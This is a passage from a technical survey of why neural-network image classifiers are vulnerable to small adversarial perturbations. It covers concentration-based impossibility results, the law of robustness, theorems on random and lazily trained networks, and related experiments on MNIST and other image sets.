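Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) showed in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if the inputs of at least one class are concentrated in a small volume. Their inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. If some classifier has robust error at most δ for an ℓ2 budget of ε, then for at least one class, a set of volume at most C exp(−dε) contains a share 1 − δ of that class's inputs, where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to the class. This is because every input that the classifier labels robustly lies at least ε from the boundary of its region, and in high dimensions almost none of a region's volume is that far from the boundary. For example, shrinking the radius of a 784-dimensional ball by a tenth reduces its volume by a factor of about 10³⁶.

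They call data of this kind concentrated. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer "localised", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure. Localisation alone is not enough for robustness, because two classes might occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues prove that it is enough if, except for a small share of the inputs, the small sets are also separated by the gap that Yang and colleagues require, about 2ε.

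One of their examples uses the same sphere as the impossibility proofs. In one class, the inputs' distances from a pole are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class fills the rest of the sphere uniformly. A flat cut at distance 0.1 from the pole separates the two. An attacker who can move each input by at most 0.01 can push only a tenth of the polar class across the cut, and almost none of the other class. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not apply, because the density at the pole is infinite.

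Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are probably localised, since people classify them robustly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried to measure this in 2026. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures, and scaled each set to several resolutions. For each class, they computed the volume of the smallest box that contains it and has sides along its principal directions. They wrote this volume as exp(−λd), where λ would be near zero if the class were spread through the cube. Average values of λ were between 0.80 and 1.28 at 32 × 32 pixels, and between 2.27 and 2.91 at 96 × 96.

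With values this large, the cube theorem gives no information about realistic attacks, because it applies usefully only when the mean squared change per pixel exceeds roughly λ/π. For λ = 0.80 that is about 0.25, enough to turn every image into uniform grey. The attacks in the study typically needed a mean squared change between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴.

The estimates of λ are rough. A box with positive volume needs more images than dimensions, and most classes had only a few hundred originals, so the researchers flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered them to get at least 30,000 per class. These variants probably occupy less space than the full class. Still, λ would have to be more than 2,000 times smaller for the theorem to guarantee anything at these budgets, and an error that large is hard to believe.

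As resolution rose, the images became more localised, which takes them further from the conditions of the impossibility proofs, yet real classifiers became easier to attack. For a classifier built on CLIP, a large pretrained image model, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the seed photographs fell tenfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not establish the cause.

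An older test by Shafahi and colleagues suggests that training is a source of fragility. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness grows in exact proportion to b. Yet ordinary training produced far more fragile classifiers for the enlarged digits, which they blame on "the weakness of the training process". After adversarial training, the perturbation needed to fool the classifier doubled when the image width doubled, consistent with the proof.

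Gilmer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ordinary MNIST. They constructed a set that contains 1% of the digits and lies at a distance of 6.59 from a typical digit, so no theorem about all sets of that size can guarantee errors closer than that. A plain convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but the estimated average distance to an error was only 1.3. An adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues had an error rate of 1.4% and an estimated distance of 5.0. Given these numbers, I doubt that geometry explains the plain network's weakness.

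### The law of robustness

The theorems above ignore the size of the model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, brought it in. Their law concerns the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it. For a smooth model this is the greatest length of the input gradient anywhere. Take n training points in d dimensions, scaled to length about 1, with labels that contain some random noise. If a model with p parameters fits the labels more closely than the noise level, then its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

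√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors.

The proof starts with a fixed function f, whose Lipschitz constant is L, and random labels of +1 or −1. Concentration of measure keeps the values of f within about L/√d of their average. The average cannot be close to both +1 and −1, so there is at least one label that f comes near with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that f fits all n points is then about exp(−nd/L²). A class of N functions has at most N times that chance of containing a good fit. A model with p parameters of bounded size behaves like a class with log N of about p, so a good fit is very unlikely unless p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the law that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

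MNIST has n = 60,000 training images of d = 784 pixels each. With as many parameters as images, the law gives a Lipschitz constant of order √784 = 28, which allows the output to go from +1 to −1 over a distance of 0.07. A smooth fit needs about nd parameters, or 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke suspect that the true dimension of MNIST is far below 784, and they call their comparison with trained networks highly speculative.

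The proof needs all its assumptions. Without noise in the labels, the class might contain a smooth function that fits the data perfectly. Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks for which the law fails when the size of the weights is not limited. But *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026, preprint) proves that the law holds for two-layer ReLU networks whatever their weights, up to a logarithmic factor. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) shows that the bound drops to √(n/p) if the data do not have concentration of measure.

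A large Lipschitz constant is also weak evidence that a classifier is fragile, because one steep place is enough to produce it. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to the universal claim by bounding the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. It proves that for finite classes of classifiers, such as networks with rounded weights, a close fit to noisy labels keeps this distance below order √(p/(nd)), which is 1/√d when p is about n.

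Neither bound helps with infinitely wide networks. As p grows, the lower bound √(nd/p) on the Lipschitz constant goes to zero, which every function satisfies. The bound is trivial well before that. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 10,000 neurons, which has about 108 million parameters, the formula gives 0.66, but any function that outputs +1 and −1 at two points of a unit sphere already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. The bound of von Berg and colleagues fails in the same way, because the distance to the boundary that it allows grows with p.

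A cleverer proof could not repair this, because large models really can fit noisy data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke describe one that places a smooth bump of height y_i at each training point:

f(x) = Σ_i g(‖x − x_i‖) y_i, with g(0) = 1 and g = 0 beyond distance 1.

Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are more than 1 apart, so the bumps do not overlap at the training points, and a model with n(d + 1) parameters can store all the bumps. This does not show that gradient descent finds such a function. Sharper versions of the law for kernel models constrain infinitely wide networks, but they rely on the formula for the trained function.

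One general bound still holds in the limit because it does not depend on p. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Wu and colleagues that the Lipschitz constant is at least of order n^(1/d) for any data distribution on a bounded region. With n points in such a region, some must be within about n^(−1/d) of each other, and noise gives some of those neighbours different labels. In high dimensions the bound is hardly a constraint. For MNIST, 60,000^(1/784) is 1.01.

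### From an error nearby to a gradient that finds it

None of these proofs uses gradient training, so they apply equally to a lookup table, a hand-written program or a person. Bubeck and Sellke believe that the law might hold without label noise, but that proving this would require studying how learning algorithms behave. They note that the law doesn't apply if training stops once the training error reaches the noise level.

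None of the proofs shows that an attacker can find the error by following the gradient. The concentration theorems also hold for a classifier that outputs only a label, which gives the attacker no gradient to follow. The gradient attack did succeed in the experiments with concentric spheres, but the theorem does not imply that it would.

Dohmatob and colleagues state a condition that fills this gap. Suppose a model labels an input x by the sign of f(x), and the gradient of f with respect to x has length at least β > 0 wherever f is positive. Moving against the gradient from a point x where f is positive lowers f by at least β per unit of distance, so it reaches the decision boundary within a distance of f(x)/β. Whether a network has such a β depends on its weights, which the proofs for arbitrary classifiers leave out.

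## Wide networks with random weights

Starting in 2020, several researchers proved that networks with random weights meet the condition of Dohmatob and colleagues, or one close to it. The theorems apply to almost any fixed input and do not depend on how the data are distributed, so they also cover data for which a robust classifier exists. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that such data are the interesting case, because people solve the same tasks without suffering from adversarial examples.

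### A random linear function

Suppose a linear model f(x) = w·x has d independent Gaussian weights with variance 1/d. For an input x of length √d, the output is Gaussian with variance ‖x‖²/d = 1, so its size is usually around 1. The input gradient is w. Its squared length is a sum of d terms that average 1/d each, so its length is close to 1. A step of about |w·x| along the gradient therefore flips the output's sign.

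For d = 10,000, the input has length 100. A perturbation of length 0.67 can flip half of all random models, and one of length 1.96, less than 2% of the input's length, can flip 95%. Much shorter perturbations rarely work, because |w·x| is below 0.01 in only 0.8% of models.

For any linear model without an offset, the distance from an input x to the decision boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between x and the weight vector w. Random vectors in a high dimension d are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 1/√d in magnitude, so random models are fragile because inputs lie close to the boundary relative to their length. The classifier with equal weights, trained from zero on two opposite points, had a cosine of exactly 1, so an attacker needed a perturbation as large as the input itself to reach the boundary.

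### What a nonlinear network needs

In a network the gradient changes from place to place, so a long gradient at x does not guarantee that a step along it works. Most of the proofs therefore establish three properties, for some fixed numbers a and c:

- The output is bounded: |f(x)| ≤ a.
- The gradient is long: ‖∇f(x)‖₂ ≥ c.
- The gradient is steady: ‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖₂ ≤ c/2 for every δ a little longer than 2a/c or shorter.

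Suppose f(x) is positive and the attacker moves in a straight line against the gradient at x. Along this line, the output falls at a rate of at least c − c/2 = c/2. After a distance of 2a/c it has fallen by at least a, so it has reached zero, and a slightly longer step makes it negative. If a and c do not depend on d, the length of this step is about 1/√d times the input's length.

Daniely and Schacham's attacker follows gradient flow on the input, so their proof does not need a steady gradient. The gradient can change direction along the way, as long as its norm does not become small.

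The proof covers fully connected ReLU networks of fixed depth in which the ratio of each layer's width to the previous layer's tends to zero. The gradient is a product of the weight matrices, with the columns for inactive neurons set to zero. A random matrix with far more columns than rows maps the unit ball onto a region that contains a ball of fixed radius, even if only a fixed fraction of its columns remain. The gradient's length therefore stays above a fixed positive bound. Within a distance of order √(ln d) from the input x, only about ln d of the clearly active neurons in a layer can switch off, so enough columns remain for this bound to hold. The output at x has magnitude at most about √(ln d), so gradient flow over a distance of that order flips its sign with probability tending to 1.

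Shamir and colleagues had earlier proved that an attacker can fool a ReLU network by changing only a few input coordinates. Their theorem doesn't limit how far each coordinate moves, and Daniely and Schacham point out that the required moves can be huge. In a linear model with 10,000 weights of size 0.01, an attacker who changes only one coordinate has to move it by 100 to shift the output by 1.

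### Two layers and one step

Bubeck and colleagues removed the need for shrinking layers in networks with one hidden layer,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x),

where each a_j is +1 or −1 at random and the entries of w_j are Gaussian with variance 1/d. Each w_j·x is then a standard Gaussian variable z. The output has variance E[σ(z)²], and the squared length of the gradient is close to E[σ′(z)²]. Both are 1/2 for ReLU, so the output is about as large compared with the gradient as in the linear model.

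If σ is smooth, the second derivative of f in a fixed direction u is

(1/√m) Σ_j a_j (w_j·u)² σ″(w_j·x).

Each (w_j·u)² is about 1/d. The terms have random signs and largely cancel, so their scaled sum is also about 1/d. The largest value of this sum over all directions u is about √d times larger, or 1/√d up to logarithmic factors. A step of length 1 therefore changes the gradient by roughly 1/√d, which is 1% for d = 10,000. The function may be far more complicated over distances comparable to √d, the length of the input.

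With ReLU, the gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off, but a rough estimate suggests that these jumps do little to hinder a one-step attack. For d = 10,000, a step of length 1 perpendicular to x turns the input by 0.01 radians and switches about 0.3% of the neurons. In a network with a million neurons, that is more than 3,000 switches. Each changes the gradient by about 1/√m in a nearly random direction, so together they change the gradient by only about 8% of its length. A one-step attack can therefore cross many boundaries between linear regions and still succeed, which agrees with the experiments on trained networks in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*.

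This estimate applies to a direction chosen without knowledge of the weights, but the gradient depends on the weights. Bubeck and colleagues handle this dependence by proving that the gradient changes little at all points of a ball around x simultaneously. They check a fine grid of points, whose number grows exponentially with d, and then bound the change between grid points. That second bound gets worse as the network widens, so the grid has to get finer. For smooth σ and a width m that is not too small, they bound the total change in the gradient by a quantity of order √((log m)/d), which is useful only if m is well below an exponential in d.

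Their theorem for smooth activations requires σ to be non-constant, with a bounded slope that does not change too abruptly. Apart from the upper limit, the width only has to exceed a constant that depends on the allowed failure probability. For ReLU, the width must be at least of order d (log d)² and less than about exp(d^0.24). In both cases, a single gradient step of bounded length succeeds with high probability.

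The ReLU theorem describes scaling and does not apply to networks of practical size. Even if every constant in its conditions were 1, no width would satisfy both limits unless d exceeded about 2 million.

For ReLU, Bubeck and colleagues add that one direction, Σ_j a_j w_j, works for every input because max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The z/2 terms add up to a linear function whose gradient is the same everywhere, and the |z|/2 terms barely change along that direction. An attacker can compute the direction once and then choose only its sign and length for each input.

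### More layers

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step attack to ReLU networks of any fixed depth whose layers may widen or narrow. The narrowest layer's width must exceed a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. Large networks meet this condition if every layer's width is at most a fixed power of every other layer's width.

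For a ReLU network without offsets, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. It follows that

f(x) = x·∇f(x).

Bartlett and colleagues show that, with random weights, the gradient at a fixed input x points in a uniformly random direction. The network's output and gradient at x are therefore related exactly as in the random linear model. A bounded output and a long gradient are easy to prove, and most of the proof is about showing that the gradient is steady.

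A network's gradients at two points differ only because some neurons are active at one point and inactive at the other. Bartlett and colleagues write the difference as a sum with one term per layer, where each term contains only that layer's changes in activation. They then bound these terms for every point in a ball around x, again using a grid.

Bottleneck layers complicate this argument. Suppose the input has 10,000 coordinates and one hidden layer has 100 neurons. The number of points in a grid on the input ball is exponential in 10,000, but the probability that a layer of about 100 random neurons fails at any one grid point is exponentially small only in 100. Adding up these probabilities over the whole grid gives no useful bound. However, every later layer depends on the input only through the bottleneck's 100 outputs, so a new grid in that 100-dimensional space is enough, and the later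 layers are wide enough to make failure unlikely at any point of this smaller grid. The narrowest layer also limits the region in which the proof shows the network to be nearly linear. The radius of this region is the square root of the narrowest width, divided by a large power of logarithms.

The proof assumes that the narrowest width is at least of order (ℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ), where ℓ is the number of hidden layers and d_max is the largest width or input dimension. With one hidden layer and a constant of 1, a network would need more than 10^780 inputs, so the theorem does not prove that networks of ordinary size are fragile, though they presumably are. Bartlett and colleagues did not try to find the best exponent.

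The theorem also needs the depth to stay fixed while the dimension grows. Each random ReLU layer makes the activations for any two inputs more alike. If θ is the angle between two vectors entering a wide layer, the cosine of the angle between the vectors that leave it is close to

(sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ.

For two perpendicular inputs, the cosine rises from 0 to 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 over the first three layers, and it tends to 1 as depth increases. Bartlett and colleagues prove that at a depth of at least d³, with suitably large widths, the output is nearly the same for every input on the unit sphere with probability at least 0.9. The output then has the same sign everywhere on the sphere, so the network, like the constant model, has no adversarial examples there.

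### Removing the upper limit on width

Bubeck and colleagues left open the case of exponentially wide networks, but suspected that these networks behave like the Gaussian process at infinite width. The earlier theorems did not rule out that they are more robust. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, ruled this out for fully connected networks of fixed depth. Their theorem requires all the widths to grow with d, but they can grow at any rate. It also covers the Gaussian process.

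Their proof has no grid, because it examines the function only at x and at the point where the attack ends. The obstacle is that the attack direction depends on the weights, and they overcome it with a technique called Gaussian conditioning. For the network with one hidden layer, let W be the matrix whose rows are the w_j, and let g = Wx be the inputs to the neurons. The slopes σ′(g_j) that appear in the gradient depend on W only through g. Now split the matrix:

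W = g xᵀ/d + W⊥,

where W⊥ acts only on directions perpendicular to x. Because W is Gaussian, W⊥ is independent of g. Someone who knows g, and therefore every slope, still knows nothing about W⊥ and can treat it as newly drawn random numbers. The gradient then consists of a part along x, of length about 1/√d, and a perpendicular Gaussian vector whose length does not shrink with d.

The same kind of splitting gives the neurons' inputs after the attack. Suppose that f(x) is positive and the attacker moves to x′ = x − s∇f(x). The input to neuron j changes from g_j to approximately

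g_j − s a_j σ′(g_j)/√m + noise,

where the noise is of order s/√d. In a network much wider than d, the noise is larger than the systematic shift in any single neuron. But the noise is nearly independent of a_j and mostly cancels in the output, while every systematic shift pushes the output down or leaves it unchanged. Adding these contributions gives

f(x′) ≈ f(x) − s E[σ′(z)²].

For ReLU, the output has a standard deviation of 0.71 before the attack, and the attack lowers the output by s/2. With s = 4 the output falls by 2, which is enough to flip its sign in about 99.5% of networks. The step has length 2.8, which is 2.8% of the input's length when d = 10,000. These figures are for the limit of large d, because the approximation has an error at any finite size.

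The activation must be continuous and non-constant. Its derivative must exist and be continuous almost everywhere, and must grow no faster than a polynomial. The success probability tends to 1 if the step size grows with d, however slowly. Montanari and Wu give an explicit probability only for networks with one hidden layer and an activation with bounded derivative. Part of their bound on the failure probability shrinks like d^(−1/4), which is still 0.1 at d = 10,000.

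For some activations, the norm of the input also matters. If σ(t) = max(0, t − 1) and the norm of x is much smaller than √d, no neuron reaches its threshold. The network then outputs zero at x and all nearby points, so a small perturbation does not change the output.

### How close the boundary is at infinite width

A successful attack shows only that the decision boundary is no further away than the length of its step. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, proved a lower bound on this distance. They work with the Gaussian process at infinite width and allow any combination of fully connected layers, convolutions, pooling and skip connections. Convolutions apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image, pooling merges neighbouring positions, and skip connections add the output of an earlier layer to a later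 one.

The proof uses the smoothness of a Gaussian process's kernel to bound how quickly the process can vary over a region. With high probability, the nearest boundary is at least about 1/√d of the input's length away, up to logarithmic factors. This fraction is the same in every ℓp norm if the input's entries are of similar size and pooling does not shrink the image more and more as d grows.

The guarantee is weak in absolute terms. For a fully connected network with d = 10,000, it ensures with 95% probability that no boundary lies within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.0003. The corresponding distance for the random linear model is 0.06. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that their constant is not sharp.

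For the matching upper limit, they rely on the concentration theorems of Gilmer, Shafahi and others, which need assumptions about the data or about classification errors. Montanari and Wu's attack gives an upper limit for each fixed input, at least in fully connected networks. Together with the lower limit, this establishes that the ℓ2 distance scales as ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors and the slowly growing step size.

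De Palma and colleagues also show that the distance to a boundary depends strongly on direction. For d = 10,000, moving 30 units from x in a direction chosen without looking at the weights has at least a 50% chance of not crossing a boundary. Following the gradient usually crosses one within two or three units.

### Convolutional networks

The attacks above work on fully connected networks, but image classifiers often use convolutions. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved that adversarial examples exist in random convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth, with no upper limit on width.

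His argument also uses concentration of measure, but applies it to the weights instead of the data. Each input has n positions, with d numbers, or channels, at each. If the first layer is random, applying the same rotation to the channel vector at every position does not change the probability distribution of the output. Drawing a random network for a fixed input is therefore equivalent to fixing the network and rotating the input at random. Suppose all activations are odd, like tanh, so that f(−x) = −f(x). Then at least half of the rotated inputs have an output ≥ 0, and at least half have an output ≤ 0. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations implies that nearly every rotated input is close to both sets.

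For odd activations, only the first layer has to be random. The other layers can have any weights that do not depend on the first layer's, which excludes weights trained together with it or on top of it. The proof does not construct an attack, and the distance within which it guarantees an adversarial example shrinks only as the number of channels grows. A colour photograph has three channels, which is too few for the bound to be informative.

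In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) use the total number of input values instead of the number of channels. They show that a single gradient step of bounded length flips the sign with probability at least 0.95. The same three-part scheme works, but standard results about random matrices with independent entries do not apply directly because a convolution reuses its weights at every position. They therefore use a Fourier transform to split the convolution into small blocks, one per frequency, and bound how much each block can stretch a vector.

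The activation must be smooth, which excludes ReLU, though they conjecture that the result extends to it. The number of channels must start above a multiple of the logarithm of the number of positions and then fall by at least a constant factor at each layer. Image networks usually do the opposite, starting with three colour channels and adding more.

| Result | Random network | Activation | Width | What it establishes |
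|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, fixed depth | ReLU | Each layer much narrower than the last | Gradient flow flips the sign |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer | Smooth | Below exponential in d | One step flips the sign |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer | ReLU | From about d (log d)² to exp(d^0.24) | One step flips the sign |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, fixed depth | ReLU | Narrowest layer above a power of the log of the widest | One step flips the sign |
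| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, fixed depth | Nearly any continuous function | No upper limit, includes infinite width | One step flips the sign |
| De Palma and colleagues | Convolutions, pooling, skip connections | ReLU | Infinite | Lower limit on distance to the boundary |
| Daniely | Convolutional, fixed depth | ReLU | No upper limit | A nearby sign change exists |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, fixed depth | Smooth | Channels shrink at each layer | One step flips the sign |

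None of these theorems covers attention layers, the main component of language models. Only the lower limit of De Palma and colleagues applies to networks with skip connections.

### No right answers to lose

An untrained network's output at x is positive or negative with about equal probability whatever the correct label is, so a perturbation that flips the sign is as likely to correct an error as to cause one. The universal claim is interesting only for accurate models, which these networks are not.

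The theorems show that gradient descent normally starts from a fragile function, so a robust network has to gain its robustness during training. In ReLU networks without offsets, the identity f(x) = x·∇f(x) holds for trained weights too, so the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary is still ‖x‖ times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the input and the gradient. With random weights, that absolute value is about 1/√d. To make the network robust to first order, training has to turn the gradient towards the input, or directly away from it for negative outputs, for most inputs.

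In small experiments, ordinary training did not make networks much more robust. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even from odd MNIST digits, with each image scaled to a vector of length 28. For most of the 1,000 digits they attacked, gradient descent on the input found an adversarial example within a few units of the original. The scaling predicted by De Palma and colleagues fit random networks well with about 100 or more input dimensions. In their experiments, training on MNIST left the distance to the boundary nearly unchanged, and training on CIFAR-10 reduced it by a factor of about three.

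These experiments do not show that trained networks are fragile for the same reason as random ones. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training, as they were before it. The proofs extend most naturally to networks whose weights hardly change during training.

De Palma and colleagues describe one learner whose decision boundary is exactly as close to the inputs as a random network's. In their setup, a random network generates the correct labels, and the learner draws its classifier by Bayesian inference, starting from the same distribution of networks. Averaged over all possible labellings, the classifier has the same distribution as an untrained network, so its boundary is just as close. It can also be accurate if the learner has seen enough labels. But because the correct labels come from a random network too, they change just as close to each input,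 so some perturbations that flip the classifier's answer will also flip the correct one.

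## Networks whose weights barely move in training

In the kernel regime, training leaves the weights close to their random starting values, so the theorems about random networks might still hold after training. Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved that they do for ReLU networks with one hidden layer,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_s a_s max(0, w_s·x).

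Every input has length 1. The entries of each weight vector w_s start as independent standard Gaussians, and the output signs a_s are random and stay fixed. This is the two-layer network of Bubeck and colleagues in different units, so a perturbation of length 1/√d here is the same fraction of the input's length as a perturbation of length 1 in their units.

### One step breaks every network near the start

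Fix an input x and a constant C0. With probability at least 1 − γ over the random start, the theorem holds simultaneously for every network whose weight vectors all lie within C0/√m of their starting values. For each of them, the single gradient step

δ = η ∇f(x), with |η| = C2/‖∇f(x)‖²,

flips the sign of the output. Its length is of order 1/√d. The width m must be at least d^2.4 and at least a multiple of log(1/γ), and at most C4 exp(d^0.24). None of the constants depends on m or d.

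The theorem does not depend on the loss function, labels or training algorithm, so it covers any weights that training reaches within the allowed distance, including by adversarial training. It also covers networks outside that distance if rescaling all their weights by a common positive factor would bring them within it, since this rescaling does not change the sign of the output.

A corollary concerns the robust error. For any data distribution on the unit sphere, with probability at least 1 − 10γ, every network in the neighbourhood has a robust error of at least 0.9 for a budget of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. To see why, call an input safe if the attack fails on it for at least one network in the neighbourhood. The expected share of safe inputs is at most γ, so by Markov's inequality the share exceeds 0.1 with probability at most 10γ. (The printed proof takes a supremum over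 networks where it needs an infimum, but the theorem holds for all the networks at once, which closes the gap.)

Each neuron's weights can move only slightly. With d = 784, m = 100,000 and C0 = 10, a weight vector of length about 28 may move by 0.03, or 0.1% of its length, but the neurons together can still fit labels of ±1. Wang and colleagues rely on earlier convergence theorems for the accuracy of these networks, in which the weights also stay near their initial values.

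### What training can change in the proof

As with random networks, the proof relies on a bounded output and a large, steady gradient. The new step is to show that these properties hold wherever the weights move within the neighbourhood.

The output is the easiest quantity to bound. Moving w_s by C0/√m changes w_s·x by at most C0/√m, and ReLU never enlarges a difference. The output sums m such terms and divides by √m, so it changes by at most C0. Its absolute value at x is therefore at most 2√(log(2/γ)) + C0.

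At random initialization, the gradient has length about √(d/2), or 0.71√d. Training changes it by moving the weights of active neurons, which contributes at most C0, and by switching neurons on or off. A neuron can switch at x only if its initial input w_s·x was within C0/√m of zero. That input is a standard Gaussian, so at most about C0√m neurons can switch. In the example above, that is 3,200 of the 100,000 neurons, and switching them changes the gradient by roughly 0.18√d. Wang and colleagues conclude that, for large d and m, the gradient still has length at least √d/4 after training.

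One step in this argument needs repair. It treats the pattern of switches as independent of the other components of the weights, but those components could affect which borderline neurons switch during training. The same proof later establishes a bound over all small subsets of neurons, which covers any such pattern and leads to the same conclusion.

To show that the gradient is steady, the proof again checks a fine grid of directions and perturbations. It has to count neurons that switch because the weights moved, the input moved, or both. When C0 is at least 1, the bound on the change in the gradient contains the term 327 C0² d^(1/4). This term grows more slowly than √d, so it is eventually negligible by comparison, but with C0 = 1 it falls below √d/4 only when d exceeds about 3 trillion. The explicit lower bound on the gradient is also useless at ordinary sizes. For d = 784, m = 100,000,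 C0 = 10 and a failure probability of 10%, it is slightly negative.

### How wide, and how far from the start

The upper bound on the width comes from the grid, as it does for random ReLU networks, and it means the theorem does not cover infinite width. The NTK limit keeps d fixed while m goes to infinity, so every sequence of networks that approaches this limit eventually exceeds the bound. With C4 = 1, no width satisfies both the upper and lower bounds until d reaches about 3 million. For MNIST, the lower bound is 8.8 million neurons. Montanari and Wu avoided the grid for random networks, but their method relies on the weights remaining Gaussian once the neurons' inputs are known, which isn't guaranteed after training.

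The constant C0 adds another restriction, because it can also depend on the number of training examples n. Wang and colleagues write that a movement of order 1/√m "precisely captures" the regime of earlier NTK papers, but this is right only about the dependence on width.

The frozen-kernel formula gives the size of this dependence. If the network starts with zero output and fits the labels y exactly, the squared length of its total weight change is yᵀK⁻¹y, where K is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. Spread over m neurons, this is a root-mean-square movement of √(yᵀK⁻¹y)/√m. At least one neuron moves that far or further, so

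C0 ≥ √(yᵀK⁻¹y).

The right-hand side is also the kernel norm of the minimum-norm interpolant. For this architecture, the kernel is

k(x, x′) = x·x′ (1/2 − θ/2π),

where θ is the angle between the inputs. Each diagonal entry of K is therefore 1/2. If the labels are random signs, the expected value of yᵀK⁻¹y is the sum of the diagonal entries of K⁻¹, which is at least 2n for any set of n inputs. Fitting random labels thus requires C0 to be around √(2n) or more. This matches the starting gradient's length of 0.71√d once n reaches d/4, which is only 196 images for MNIST, and by then the lower bound on the gradient has nothing left.

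A constant C0 is enough if n stays fixed as d grows, or if the labels follow patterns that the kernel fits easily. The theorem does not cover a network that memorises noisy labels on a large dataset. That network may still be fragile, because its output at the training inputs is ±1 however far the weights moved, so the proof's bound of about C0 on the output is very loose.

### Zeros and ones

Wang and colleagues tested the scaling on images of the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, with 12,665 training images and 2,115 test images. They resized the images to vary d from 25 to 784, and trained networks of width 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 by stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss. They stopped training if any neuron moved further than C0/√m, with C0 between 10 and 40. Every trained network had a test error below 1%.

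The gradient's length grew roughly like √d. For each test image, the smallest step along the gradient that flipped the prediction shrank like 1/√d relative to the length of the input. All the widths tested were far below the 8.8 million that the theorem requires for full-size images, so the scaling holds beyond the cases the proof covers. Networks with a larger C0 needed larger perturbations.

A second experiment used adversarial training. After each weight update, the researchers moved any neuron that had left the allowed region back to its edge. They then attacked the trained networks with multi-step PGD. At width 1,000 and C0 = 10, robust accuracy fell sharply at a perturbation length of about 5/√d and was zero just above that threshold. For full-size images the threshold is 0.18, or 18% of the input's length, which is small but perceptible. For 25-pixel images it equals the length of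 the input, so the theorem is of no practical use there.

The 5 in this threshold probably reflects the choice of C0. About half the neurons are active at any input, so moving them all by 10/√m can raise the output by at most about 5. If the gradient keeps its starting length of about 20, the boundary can be at most about 0.25 away. The measured distance of 0.18 is close to that, which suggests that adversarial training achieved much of the distance that the limit on weight movement allows.

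They also fixed the budget at 0.2 with d = 784, and varied the width and the allowed movement. Adversarial training produced networks that resisted every PGD attack when the weights could move slightly more than 25/√m, but robust accuracy dropped to zero when they could move much less. At width 1,000, the critical movement is 0.79, less than 3% of a weight vector's length. A network can therefore learn to resist PGD on this task while its weights move only a few per cent. However, the task is very easy, and resisting PGD does not prove that a network is robust. Wang and colleagues suggest that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime, but in this experiment the value of C0 seems to matter more than whether the weights move a lot.

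### What remains without the random start

In the theorem of Wang and colleagues, the large input gradient comes entirely from the random initialisation, and the proof subtracts everything that training might contribute. Hou and colleagues use mirrored initialisation, a paired scheme that makes the network's initial output zero for every input. The initial input gradient is therefore also zero, so the proof no longer works, but whether the trained network is robust depends on the data.

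Take two training inputs, a unit vector u with label +1 and its opposite −u with label −1. Their kernel value k(u, −u) is zero, because the angle between them is π, so K is half the identity matrix. With a mirrored start, the infinitely wide network converges to

f(x) = 2k(x, u) − 2k(x, −u) = x·u.

Combining the two ReLU kernels gives the same classifier that a linear model trained from zero finds on two opposite points. Its decision boundary is at distance 1 from both inputs. With an ordinary random start, training also brings the outputs to ±1, but the network keeps a gradient of length about 0.71√d from initialization. On this dataset, the random start causes all the fragility by putting the boundary only about 1.4/√d from the inputs, or 0.05 for d = 784.

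Now take n training inputs x_1, …, x_n that are perpendicular to one another, with any labels. K is again half the identity matrix, and the mirrored network's gradient at x_j is

∇f(x_j) = y_j x_j + ½ Σ_{i≠j} y_i x_i.

For large n, the gradient at x_j has length about √n/2, while the output there is ±1. The distance to the boundary is therefore about 2/√n, and a direct calculation along the attack direction confirms this. For n = d = 784, the distance is about 0.07, nearly as small as with the random start in the previous example. Yet the inputs are √2 apart, so a classifier could give each input's label to every point within 0.7 of that input. The perturbation that fools this network combines small amounts of all the other training inputs, each signed by its label. Each contributes little, but together they outweigh the training example at x_j.

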